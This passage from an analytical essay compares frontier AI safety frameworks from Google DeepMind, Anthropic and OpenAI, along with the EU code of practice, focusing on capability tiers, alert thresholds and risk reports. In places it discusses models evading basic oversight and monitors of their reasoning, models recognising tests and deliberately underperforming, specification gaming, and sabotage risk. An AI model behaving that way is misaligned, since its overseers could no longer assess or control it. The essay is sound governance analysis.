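Even so, the tracked tier changes what Google has to do, which OpenAI's Medium rating alone never did. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research institute GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels for this reason and recommends that other developers consider something similar. It also points out that Google never explains where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. OpenAI, by contrast, gives figures for severe harm. Version 2.0 of Google's framework had referred to a "mass casualty event", which was rough but more specific.

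A vague boundary does less damage when the duties on either side are similar. If Google wrongly places a model in the tracked tier, it still has to assess and reduce the risk. But it doesn't have to write a safety case, and a written argument would be especially useful for a borderline model. The sensible rule would be to write one whenever staff can't tell which tier a model belongs in.

### The stealth level

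A model reaches the second tracked level if it can discover and use details of its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further protections, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This definition differs by only a few words from that of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, which Google had included in its framework since February 2025.

In version 3.0, Google described its misalignment thresholds as illustrative and set no rule for accepting the risk. A model that reaches the same threshold now needs periodic risk assessments, and Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. Google can do so by showing that its protections work or by concluding that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. The GovAI commentator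 calls the definition vague and finds it unclear which tests would show whether a model meets it. The complaint is fair because what staff can "rule out" depends partly on how hard they have looked.

In version 3.1, Google dropped Instrumental Reasoning Level 2. A model reached that level when Google could not rule out a serious loss of control even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Google had no safeguard for this level, only research in progress, and a threshold with no response is awkward to keep in a policy. But the threshold was useful because it marked where the main safeguard for level 1 stops working.

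Google could still find through its periodic risk assessments that monitoring is no longer enough, because the assessments cover the company's defenses as well as the model's abilities. But that point is no longer a threshold in the framework.

Google groups the stealth level with its two AI research thresholds in a single domain, as the lower step. But stealth and the ability to speed up AI research are different capabilities, and a model could have either without the other. Strictly speaking, only CBRN gained a tier in April 2026, going from two to three.

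### Cyberattack and manipulation

Google set no tracked level for cyberattack or harmful manipulation. Its only explanation is that it may add tracked levels for further risks "as our threat modeling develops". That is easy to accept for manipulation, because Google calls research on severe manipulation nascent and its one manipulation threshold exploratory, so it would have very little basis for setting a lower one.

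The omission is stranger for cyberattack, where Google has defined thresholds since 2024. The threshold it removed in September 2025 would have worked well as a tracked level, because automated attacks on poorly defended organizations can do significant damage without reaching the scale of an attack on critical infrastructure.

Perhaps Google's current models would all cross such a threshold. A tier that includes every frontier model can't distinguish between them, although it can still impose a duty on all of them. Google may also think that its early-warning system already serves the purpose of a lower cyber tier. It has not said so, but the idea is plausible enough that the system is worth examining.

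### How alert thresholds work

An alert threshold exists because developers test models at intervals, and a model can cross a critical level between tests. In 2024 Google tied the safety buffer to the length of that interval. It aimed to test whenever effective compute had grown sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would choose tests that a model was sure to pass before coming within one interval of a critical level.

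Suppose a model would reach a critical level at 60 units of effective compute. The 2024 rule required it to pass the warning test by 10 units. If it failed at 9 units, Google would test it again at 54, and it would pass before reaching 60.

Google dropped these figures in version 2.0 and promised only to test regularly. Under version 3.1, staff compare a model with the last fully assessed version after finishing a round of post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a usable one). They look at features such as size and scores on general benchmarks. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version gets one if its capabilities have grown enough to undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

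In the full assessment, staff run what Google calls early warning evaluations. They give the model tools and extra computing power so the results reflect what a capable user could get out of it. They then use the results, expert opinion and other evidence to judge whether the model has reached the alert threshold. If it has, they work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

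If staff conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the response plan may instead include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". Google can therefore move the threshold that the model has just crossed. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the suggested response to a model far from the critical level was to add further capability assessments.

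It makes sense to allow this because every new model may pass a threshold on an old benchmark long before any of them is dangerous, which would lead to alarm fatigue. Google may also lower a threshold, or test more often, if fast progress has made the buffer too small.

The weakness is that Google sets the threshold, judges the distance and decides whether to move the threshold, and the framework gives no values for any of the three. An outsider can't tell whether Google moved the threshold to correct a bad test or to make a launch easier. Publishing the old value, the new value and the reason for the change would mostly solve this and reveal little that an attacker could use.

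The buffer may also be too small. Google now describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels, which would give little warning of a jump like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

### Whether an alert threshold creates a hidden tier

The band between an alert threshold and a critical level arguably counts as a tier. Like a capability threshold, an alert threshold obliges Google to act when a model crosses it, in this case by investigating and making a plan. If the plan includes safeguards, Google treats models in the band differently from models below it. On this view, Google has three tiers for cyberattack and has published the boundary of only one.

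But the position of an alert threshold depends on how often Google tests and how fast models improve, as well as on how dangerous they are. If Google tested twice as often, it could safely put the alert threshold closer to the critical level, even if the models were just as dangerous. Two models that reach the alert threshold a year apart may therefore have reached different levels of capability. The GovAI commentator draws the same distinction, describing tracked levels as substantive thresholds and alert thresholds as signs that a model may be approaching a critical level.

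It is better not to count alert thresholds as tiers. A tier should let people compare models over time, so its boundary must either stay fixed or change publicly. An alert threshold can still serve much of the practical purpose of a lower tier if the response plan includes real safeguards and doesn't simply move the threshold.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' published terms, records in its entry *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* that Google rated the model as reaching the alert threshold for cyberattack but not the critical level. Google kept its mitigations active.

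That is more informative than a rating of "below critical" would have been, because it shows that the model was within the range Google worries about, though not how far into it. A successor could be considerably better at cyberattack and receive the same description, which is escalation within a tier. A tracked level for cyberattack would help only if it fell inside that range, and a published score with the critical level marked on the same scale might help more.

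Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 30 that Google was withholding Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Google gave it first to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that these users had access without the usual guardrails, and Google credited the model with finding a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Less than two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

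The choice of first users suggests that cyberattack was a central worry. Yet none of Google's tiers requires a staged release. Under version 3.1, a smaller release counts as one reason to judge the remaining risk acceptable, and Google may skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. An outsider who knew Argon's cyber tier could not have predicted the two-week delay before public release, or what had to happen before it ended.

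The tracked levels affected how Google assessed Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) still treated misalignment as an exploratory topic outside the four main risk domains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses loss of control and CBRN against both critical and tracked levels, but cyberattack and manipulation against critical levels only. For CBRN, Google also considered whether the model might recognize tests or deliberately underperform on them, which could put a dangerous model in too low a tier. A separate alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose.

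Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, so Argon appears to fall short of the lower critical level. It also found that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The tracked level in this domain concerns stealth, so the danger from this automation is rising below the lowest threshold that measures it.

Google made this gap harder to notice when it reworded the threshold. In 2024, a model reached the lower AI research level if it "could" significantly accelerate research. Version 2.0 changed this to "can or has been used" to do so, and since version 3.0 the wording has been "has been used". A model can now reach the level only after the acceleration has happened. Google may use evidence about its own research progress to anticipate this, but any warning depends on an alert threshold that Google can move. A tracked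 level based on the share of research work that models can do unaided would oblige Google to act while that share is still rising.

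## Anthropic: numbered safety levels and models that could not be placed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also struggled to define a threshold for automated AI research, and has rewritten its threshold three times since March 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first frontier safety framework and used one numbered scale for all models. The policy now has four separate thresholds, and Anthropic relies more on a regular written report about overall risk. It made this change partly because it kept building models it could not confidently place on the original scale.

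### A scale borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use. These range from level 1, where staff handle harmless microbes on an open bench, to level 4, where they wear sealed suits to work with viruses such as Ebola.

In the 2023 policy, ASL-1 meant a model with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 meant a model that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave no more practical help than a search engine, and Anthropic put its own models there. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic named ASL-4 but did not define it.

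Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left the upper levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. It planned to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. The plan was reasonable, but it put Anthropic in a harder position than that of a laboratory director, who can look up the requirements for biosafety level 4 before ordering Ebola samples.

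Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 2.1 of the policy, in March 2025, less than two months before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. OpenAI later had trouble with the same kind of gap because its Critical tier had no safeguard standard when Astra arrived.

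### Separating thresholds from safeguards

In 2023, "ASL-3" could refer either to a model or to the protections it needed. In version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic limited the term to protections and introduced separate capability thresholds. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company wanted to match safeguards to specific capabilities, not to broad categories of model.

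Biosafety already worked this way. Biologists sort microbes into risk groups and laboratories into containment levels, and the two usually match but don't have to. A laboratory may need stricter containment to grow a microbe in large volumes than to study a small sample.

Under the 2023 policy, each level was a tier, and a model had one level overall. From October 2024, a model had a separate position in each risk domain, and a threshold could require one standard for security and another for deployment. By version 2.1, Anthropic had two thresholds for CBRN weapons and two for AI research, so each domain had three tiers. But it had written only two safeguard standards in any detail, ASL-2 and ASL-3. Threshold numbers also didn't always match the numbers of the standards they required, since a model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold needed ASL-3 security. Anyone who heard that a model was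 "under ASL-3" could therefore no longer tell which threshold it had crossed.

Anthropic also downgraded one of its original thresholds. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on the internet without human help would have needed ASL-3 protections. Version 2.0 turned this into a "checkpoint", which prompts further tests and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought such abilities justified ASL-3.

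Another change in version 2.0 had a larger effect on later decisions. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance, but now required staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. If they could not, the model would get the stronger safeguards. The company also dropped its fixed safety buffer of six times the effective compute. It admitted in a note on its policy page that the tests in one domain had never been designed to establish that buffer, because its methods could not support confident predictions.

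### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having concluded that the model needed it. The relevant threshold, CBRN-3, was for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use the model scored 63%. The trial measured the quality of plans, not the ability to make a weapon, so it didn't show that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. But the improvement was too large for Anthropic to rule that out, as it had for every earlier model. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution and concluded that the model had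 not reached the next weapons threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, remained at ASL-2.

The main new protections were classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous biological and chemical content and block it. Anthropic also tightened security against theft of the weights. But eight days before the release, it had issued version 2.2 of the policy, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The argument is sound for this threshold, but Anthropic still narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before first using it, without changing its name.

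Assigning a model a safety level also did not guarantee that its protections were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. According to a report carried by Webull, the company found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

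Anthropic's decision to round up was a good one, and it was practical because the company had already designed the ASL-3 safeguards, whose cost it later described as reasonable. Rounding up is much harder when a developer hasn't designed the next set of safeguards or can't put them in place.

### The next two thresholds

Anthropic soon had the same difficulty with the next weapons threshold, CBRN-4, which was for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, participants produced much better laboratory protocols than with earlier models, but the protocols still contained errors serious enough to make them fail. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CBRN-4, but warned in its system card that it might soon be unable to rule this out for new models.

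By February 2026, Anthropic was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, and the results were also ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

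In AI research, the next threshold was AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule the threshold out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. It decided that the model was below AI R&D-4 but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

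The survey is weak evidence because the respondents were Anthropic employees judging whether a product could do a colleague's job. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that came in after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence Anthropic originally presented.

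Anthropic handled this uncertainty differently than it had with Claude Opus 4. A model above AI R&D-4 would have needed an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. The company did not treat Claude Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold, but it published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. It had tried this approach in the summer of 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered its deployed models and found the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Writing such a report takes little work compared with securing a model against a foreign state, so Anthropic could do much of what the higher tier required without settling whether the model belonged there.

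### Version 3.0

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy. It gave three reasons. First, uncertainty about whether models had crossed thresholds made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. Third, some protections planned for the upper levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND, whose security scale Google uses, describes the scale's top level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

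Anthropic said that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it divided the policy into what it will do regardless of what others do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that the industry protect a model that could help make novel biological weapons with security at roughly RAND's fourth level. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

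Anthropic now uses the ASL names only to describe protections already in use. It no longer lists controls by level for future models, an approach it came to consider "overly rigid". It recommends that developers make a strong argument that a given harm is unlikely, and leaves them to decide how to achieve this.

| Version | Weapons thresholds | AI research thresholds | Autonomy or misalignment thresholds |
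|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | 1 | 1 | None, but one checkpoint |
| 2.1, March 2025 | 2 | 2 | None, but one checkpoint |
| 3.0 to 3.4, 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The number of thresholds in 2026 is the same as in March 2025, but the thresholds are different. The two weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and the other for novel kinds. The new misalignment threshold covers models that an organization relies on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later.

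The most important change for the number of tiers was in AI research. Anthropic removed AI R&D-4 and kept only a threshold resembling the higher one, AI R&D-5, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It did so the same month it reported growing difficulty in ruling out AI R&D-4. A model can now go from helping researchers to replacing junior ones without necessarily crossing a threshold, which is a clear case of escalation within a tier. Anthropic seems to recognize the problem, noting beside the remaining threshold that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards. As of version 3.4, it had not added one.

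### Redrawing the remaining thresholds

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, and two of the revisions changed the AI research threshold.

| Version | When a model or company crosses the main AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling |
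| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but explicitly about progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or overall progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

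Suppose that developers normally triple their computing power and triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

The clarification in version 3.1 made a large difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers must be before overall progress doubles. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up from internal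 models at about twelvefold. Self-reports may be too generous, but even a much smaller figure would pass a threshold based on doubled productivity.

Version 3.4 also clarified that the second test compares the pace of progress with its earlier pace, not with what it would have been without AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth in effective compute from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research made up the whole difference. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because ninefold growth takes two threefold increases. But it would be no faster than before, so Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed under this test. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the creation of better AI systems.

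That aim is coherent, but the resulting threshold measures the pace of the field as well as what a model can do. Two identical models could fall on different sides of it depending on the supply of chips. If the chip shortage ended, progress could speed up sharply with no change in the model, so the threshold may not give much warning. Google's lower AI research threshold has a similar weakness, because a model reaches it only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's wording is better in one respect, because it includes a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

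Version 3.3, in May 2026, revised the threshold for novel weapons. A model now crosses the threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, which would normally need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The model would have to enable that team to design and deploy a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 without such a recruit. The baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023, so it doesn't rise as AI tools improve.

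This definition is much more specific than CBRN-4 was, which should make it easier to test. It also requires more of the model, because replacing a leading specialist is harder than substantially helping a team. But the team no longer has to be part of a state program, so it isn't obvious whether a given model would cross the new threshold earlier or later than the old one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses both redrawn thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observes that the definitions have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. Added detail is often an improvement, and a company learns the most about a threshold when its models get close to it. But that is also when the company has the strongest commercial reason to prefer a later threshold. Both clarifications of the AI research threshold ruled out a reading under which Anthropic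 would have crossed it sooner. They may well reflect what the company always meant, as it says of version 3.1, but outsiders cannot check. It would help if Anthropic assessed its current models under both the old and new wording each time it changed a threshold.

### Whether progress has doubled

The threshold began to matter in practice in the autumn of 2026. METR spent several months examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. He also describes estimates rising from at least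 1.5 in late September to about 1.7, and then to about 1.9 once the calculation included unreleased models.

Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Both positions fit METR's estimate, because its range includes the threshold of 2. Cotra's reading is somewhat better supported because an expected doubling counts, and Anthropic's statement comes close to saying that it expects one.

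METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, so later models may be no easier to place.

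According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by mid-November. The article is a short AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence that the company formally declared the threshold crossed.

Crossing a threshold would have real but limited consequences. Anthropic promises to keep central logs of all critical AI development, complete ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish a risk report with outside review. It promises to delay development or deployment only in certain cases, such as when it has a significant lead over competitors, or when all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk.

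### Risk Reports in place of finer tiers

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models, and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models it has already analyzed. Staff describe what the models can do, how they behave and which protections are in place, and then argue for a conclusion about the remaining risk. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

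The misalignment section of the August 2026 report makes such an argument from eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that any known misalignment would do little expected harm, and that Anthropic would probably catch most of the dangerous actions a misaligned model might take. Readers can challenge any of these claims. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

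A report like this can show an increase in risk that crosses no threshold. Between February and August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose to "low" because of the gap in the classifiers. A scale based only on capabilities would not have shown this second increase, because the safeguards had failed but the models had not become more capable.

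Regular reports may also make a company more honest. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, a model crossing a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly protections or even pause, so the company had a reason not to admit that a crossing had happened. A company that has to discuss the risk every few months, whatever the tier, has less to gain from denying that a model has crossed a threshold.

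But the ratings in these reports are also a kind of tier, with fewer rules attached. Anthropic does not define a boundary between "very low" and "low" in the policy, and moving from one to the other doesn't oblige it to do anything. The ratings resemble OpenAI's old Medium label here. A stricter rule applies if Anthropic finds that risk across the industry is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it. The report then needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

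Critics of version 3.0 object most to the loss of commitments fixed in advance. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can publicly report that the risk is unacceptably high and go ahead anyway, provided it explains why. A written argument is also easier to adjust than a rule. Mowshowitz complains that the August report effectively concedes several of his objections and then reaches the same conclusions.

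Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which publishes such posts as the writers' own views. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They became more positive on closer study. The old commitment let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent ones, and they had always doubted that the company would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic won't keep, and they note that it did not weaken any protection already in place. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the transparency, and that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

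Their case for honesty is convincing for the upper levels, because Anthropic had never defined ASL-4 and so gave up a promise with little content. It is weaker for AI R&D-4. That threshold carried a specific duty, which Anthropic was able to fulfill and had in effect already fulfilled for Claude Opus 4.6. The company could have kept this tier while being just as frank about the ones above it.

Outside review has improved since Williams and Freund wrote. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. METR had far more access for its November assessment of AI research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so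 readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

Reviews also take time. The August report covered models as of July 15 and came out on August 14. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on November 5. By the time the public learned that the July models might have crossed an early warning threshold, nearly four months had passed and Anthropic had newer models. A threshold that automatically triggers a duty can work faster, if staff can tell when a model has crossed it.

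On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Since version 3.1 of its policy, the company has stated explicitly that it may pause even when no commitment requires it. An outsider could not have predicted this pause from the policy's thresholds and can't use them to work out when it should end. Anthropic updated its policy page two days after the pause began and still lists version 3.4 as current.

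In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in AI companies, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (Amodei, 2026). Lawmakers would have to choose a speed and a way to measure it, and Anthropic's repeated attempts to define a doubling of progress suggest this would be difficult.

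## The European code and proposals for common tiers

The European Union has rules on how developers should define tiers but lets them choose how many to use. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice.

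In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that deals with tiers. Meta and NVIDIA are not on the list. Seven of the twelve developers whose policies METR compared have signed at least that chapter.

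### What the code requires of a tier

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted, a developer must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. It must define them by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as the model's propensities or an estimate of the risk. At least one must be a tier the model has not reached.

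If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the developer can usually choose another test of whether the risk is acceptable. But it must use tiers for the four risks that the code names: CBRN weapons, cyber offense, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The developer must also describe, in broad terms, the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must estimate, with reasons, when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The developer may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model, abilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that fail.

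CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must do so in advance so that they can't relax their standards just before a launch. But a developer can still revise its framework at any time, provided it records what changed and why. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its AI research threshold and explained the changes in this way.

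### The smallest number that complies

The code does not set a total number of tiers. If a model has crossed no thresholds in a risk domain, the developer needs one threshold above the model's current capabilities, which creates two tiers. Across the four risks the code names, that makes four thresholds. Amazon's framework, which sets one threshold per domain, would meet this requirement in the domains it covers as long as Amazon's models stay below those thresholds.

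The minimum number of tiers rises as models improve. A developer whose model has crossed k thresholds in a domain needs at least k + 1 thresholds there, which makes k + 2 tiers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its first weapons threshold, so a developer with a model like that needs at least three tiers in that domain.

A developer could keep the number of tiers at two by deleting each threshold once all its models had crossed it and requiring that threshold's safeguards for every model it sells. That would be reasonable for a company that sells only frontier models. A company that also sells smaller models would have to protect them to the same standard, so it would probably keep the lower threshold.

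This moving minimum limits escalation within the top tier, because the developer has to add another threshold above any model that reaches it. But the code doesn't limit how far above, so a developer could set the next threshold so high that no model would reach it for years. The required forecast is a partial check, because a regulator who read "not before 2035" would have grounds to ask for a lower threshold.

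### OpenAI's tiers under the code

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy the European code and California's law with one document. For cyber offense and CBRN weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the definitions of High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also had to describe the range below them, which it had left without a name since April 2025. For CBRN, Tier 1 covers everything from a model barely more useful than a search engine to one that lowers barriers for experts. In 2023, OpenAI would probably have rated the weaker model Low and the stronger one Medium.

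| Duty under the code | What OpenAI's public document contains |
|---|---|
| Tiers for each named risk | Three each for cyber offense, CBRN and loss of control; none for harmful manipulation |
| Measurable tiers | A reference to test scores fixed in advance, but not the scores |
| A tier that the model has not reached | Tier 3, which Astra now appears to have reached in cyber offense |
| Safeguards for each tier | General measures, not sorted by tier |
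| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | None |
| Safety margin | OpenAI has treated models as crossing thresholds it could not rule out |

Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. OpenAI calls the document a public summary of the framework it maintains for the code, so the EU's AI Office may have seen more. The lack of tiers for harmful manipulation is harder to justify. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release addresses this risk better than testing before release. This is sensible for influence campaigns, which depend on what people do with a model over weeks, but the code makes no exception for harmful manipulation.

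In September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cyber offense, which corresponds to Tier 3. If Tier 3 is still the highest, Astra has no unreached tier above it, and the text of the code implies that OpenAI needs a fourth, though OpenAI has not said so publicly. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, which leaves room for another tier. A model that routinely defeated such targets would be more dangerous and would probably need different protections. OpenAI may address this when it finishes rewriting the Preparedness Framework, a revision reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

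The code requires a description of the safeguards for each tier, which addresses gaps like OpenAI's missing safeguards standard for its Critical tier. This requirement might not have helped much in OpenAI's case, because the description need only be "high-level", and a sentence about stronger isolation and monitoring could satisfy that.

OpenAI's document also uses a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework does. It covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. But its thresholds for cyber offense and CBRN weapons are nearly the same as the framework's. A model that helps an expert carry out an attack that kills 100 people might therefore remain in Tier 1, even though the attack would count as severe.

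Loss of control can be awkward to fit into three tiers. To reach Tier 2, a model must match an expert human on long, complex tasks and also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. A model could easily have the first ability without the second, and OpenAI doesn't say which tier such a model would belong in. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

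### California and New York

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's Senate Bill 53 sets a number of tiers, and both leave large developers to choose their own thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad, so any preference its officials show about the number of tiers could spread.

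### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, made the most detailed attempt at a common standard for tiers. It brought together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) set out the results in June, a month before the Commission published the final code.

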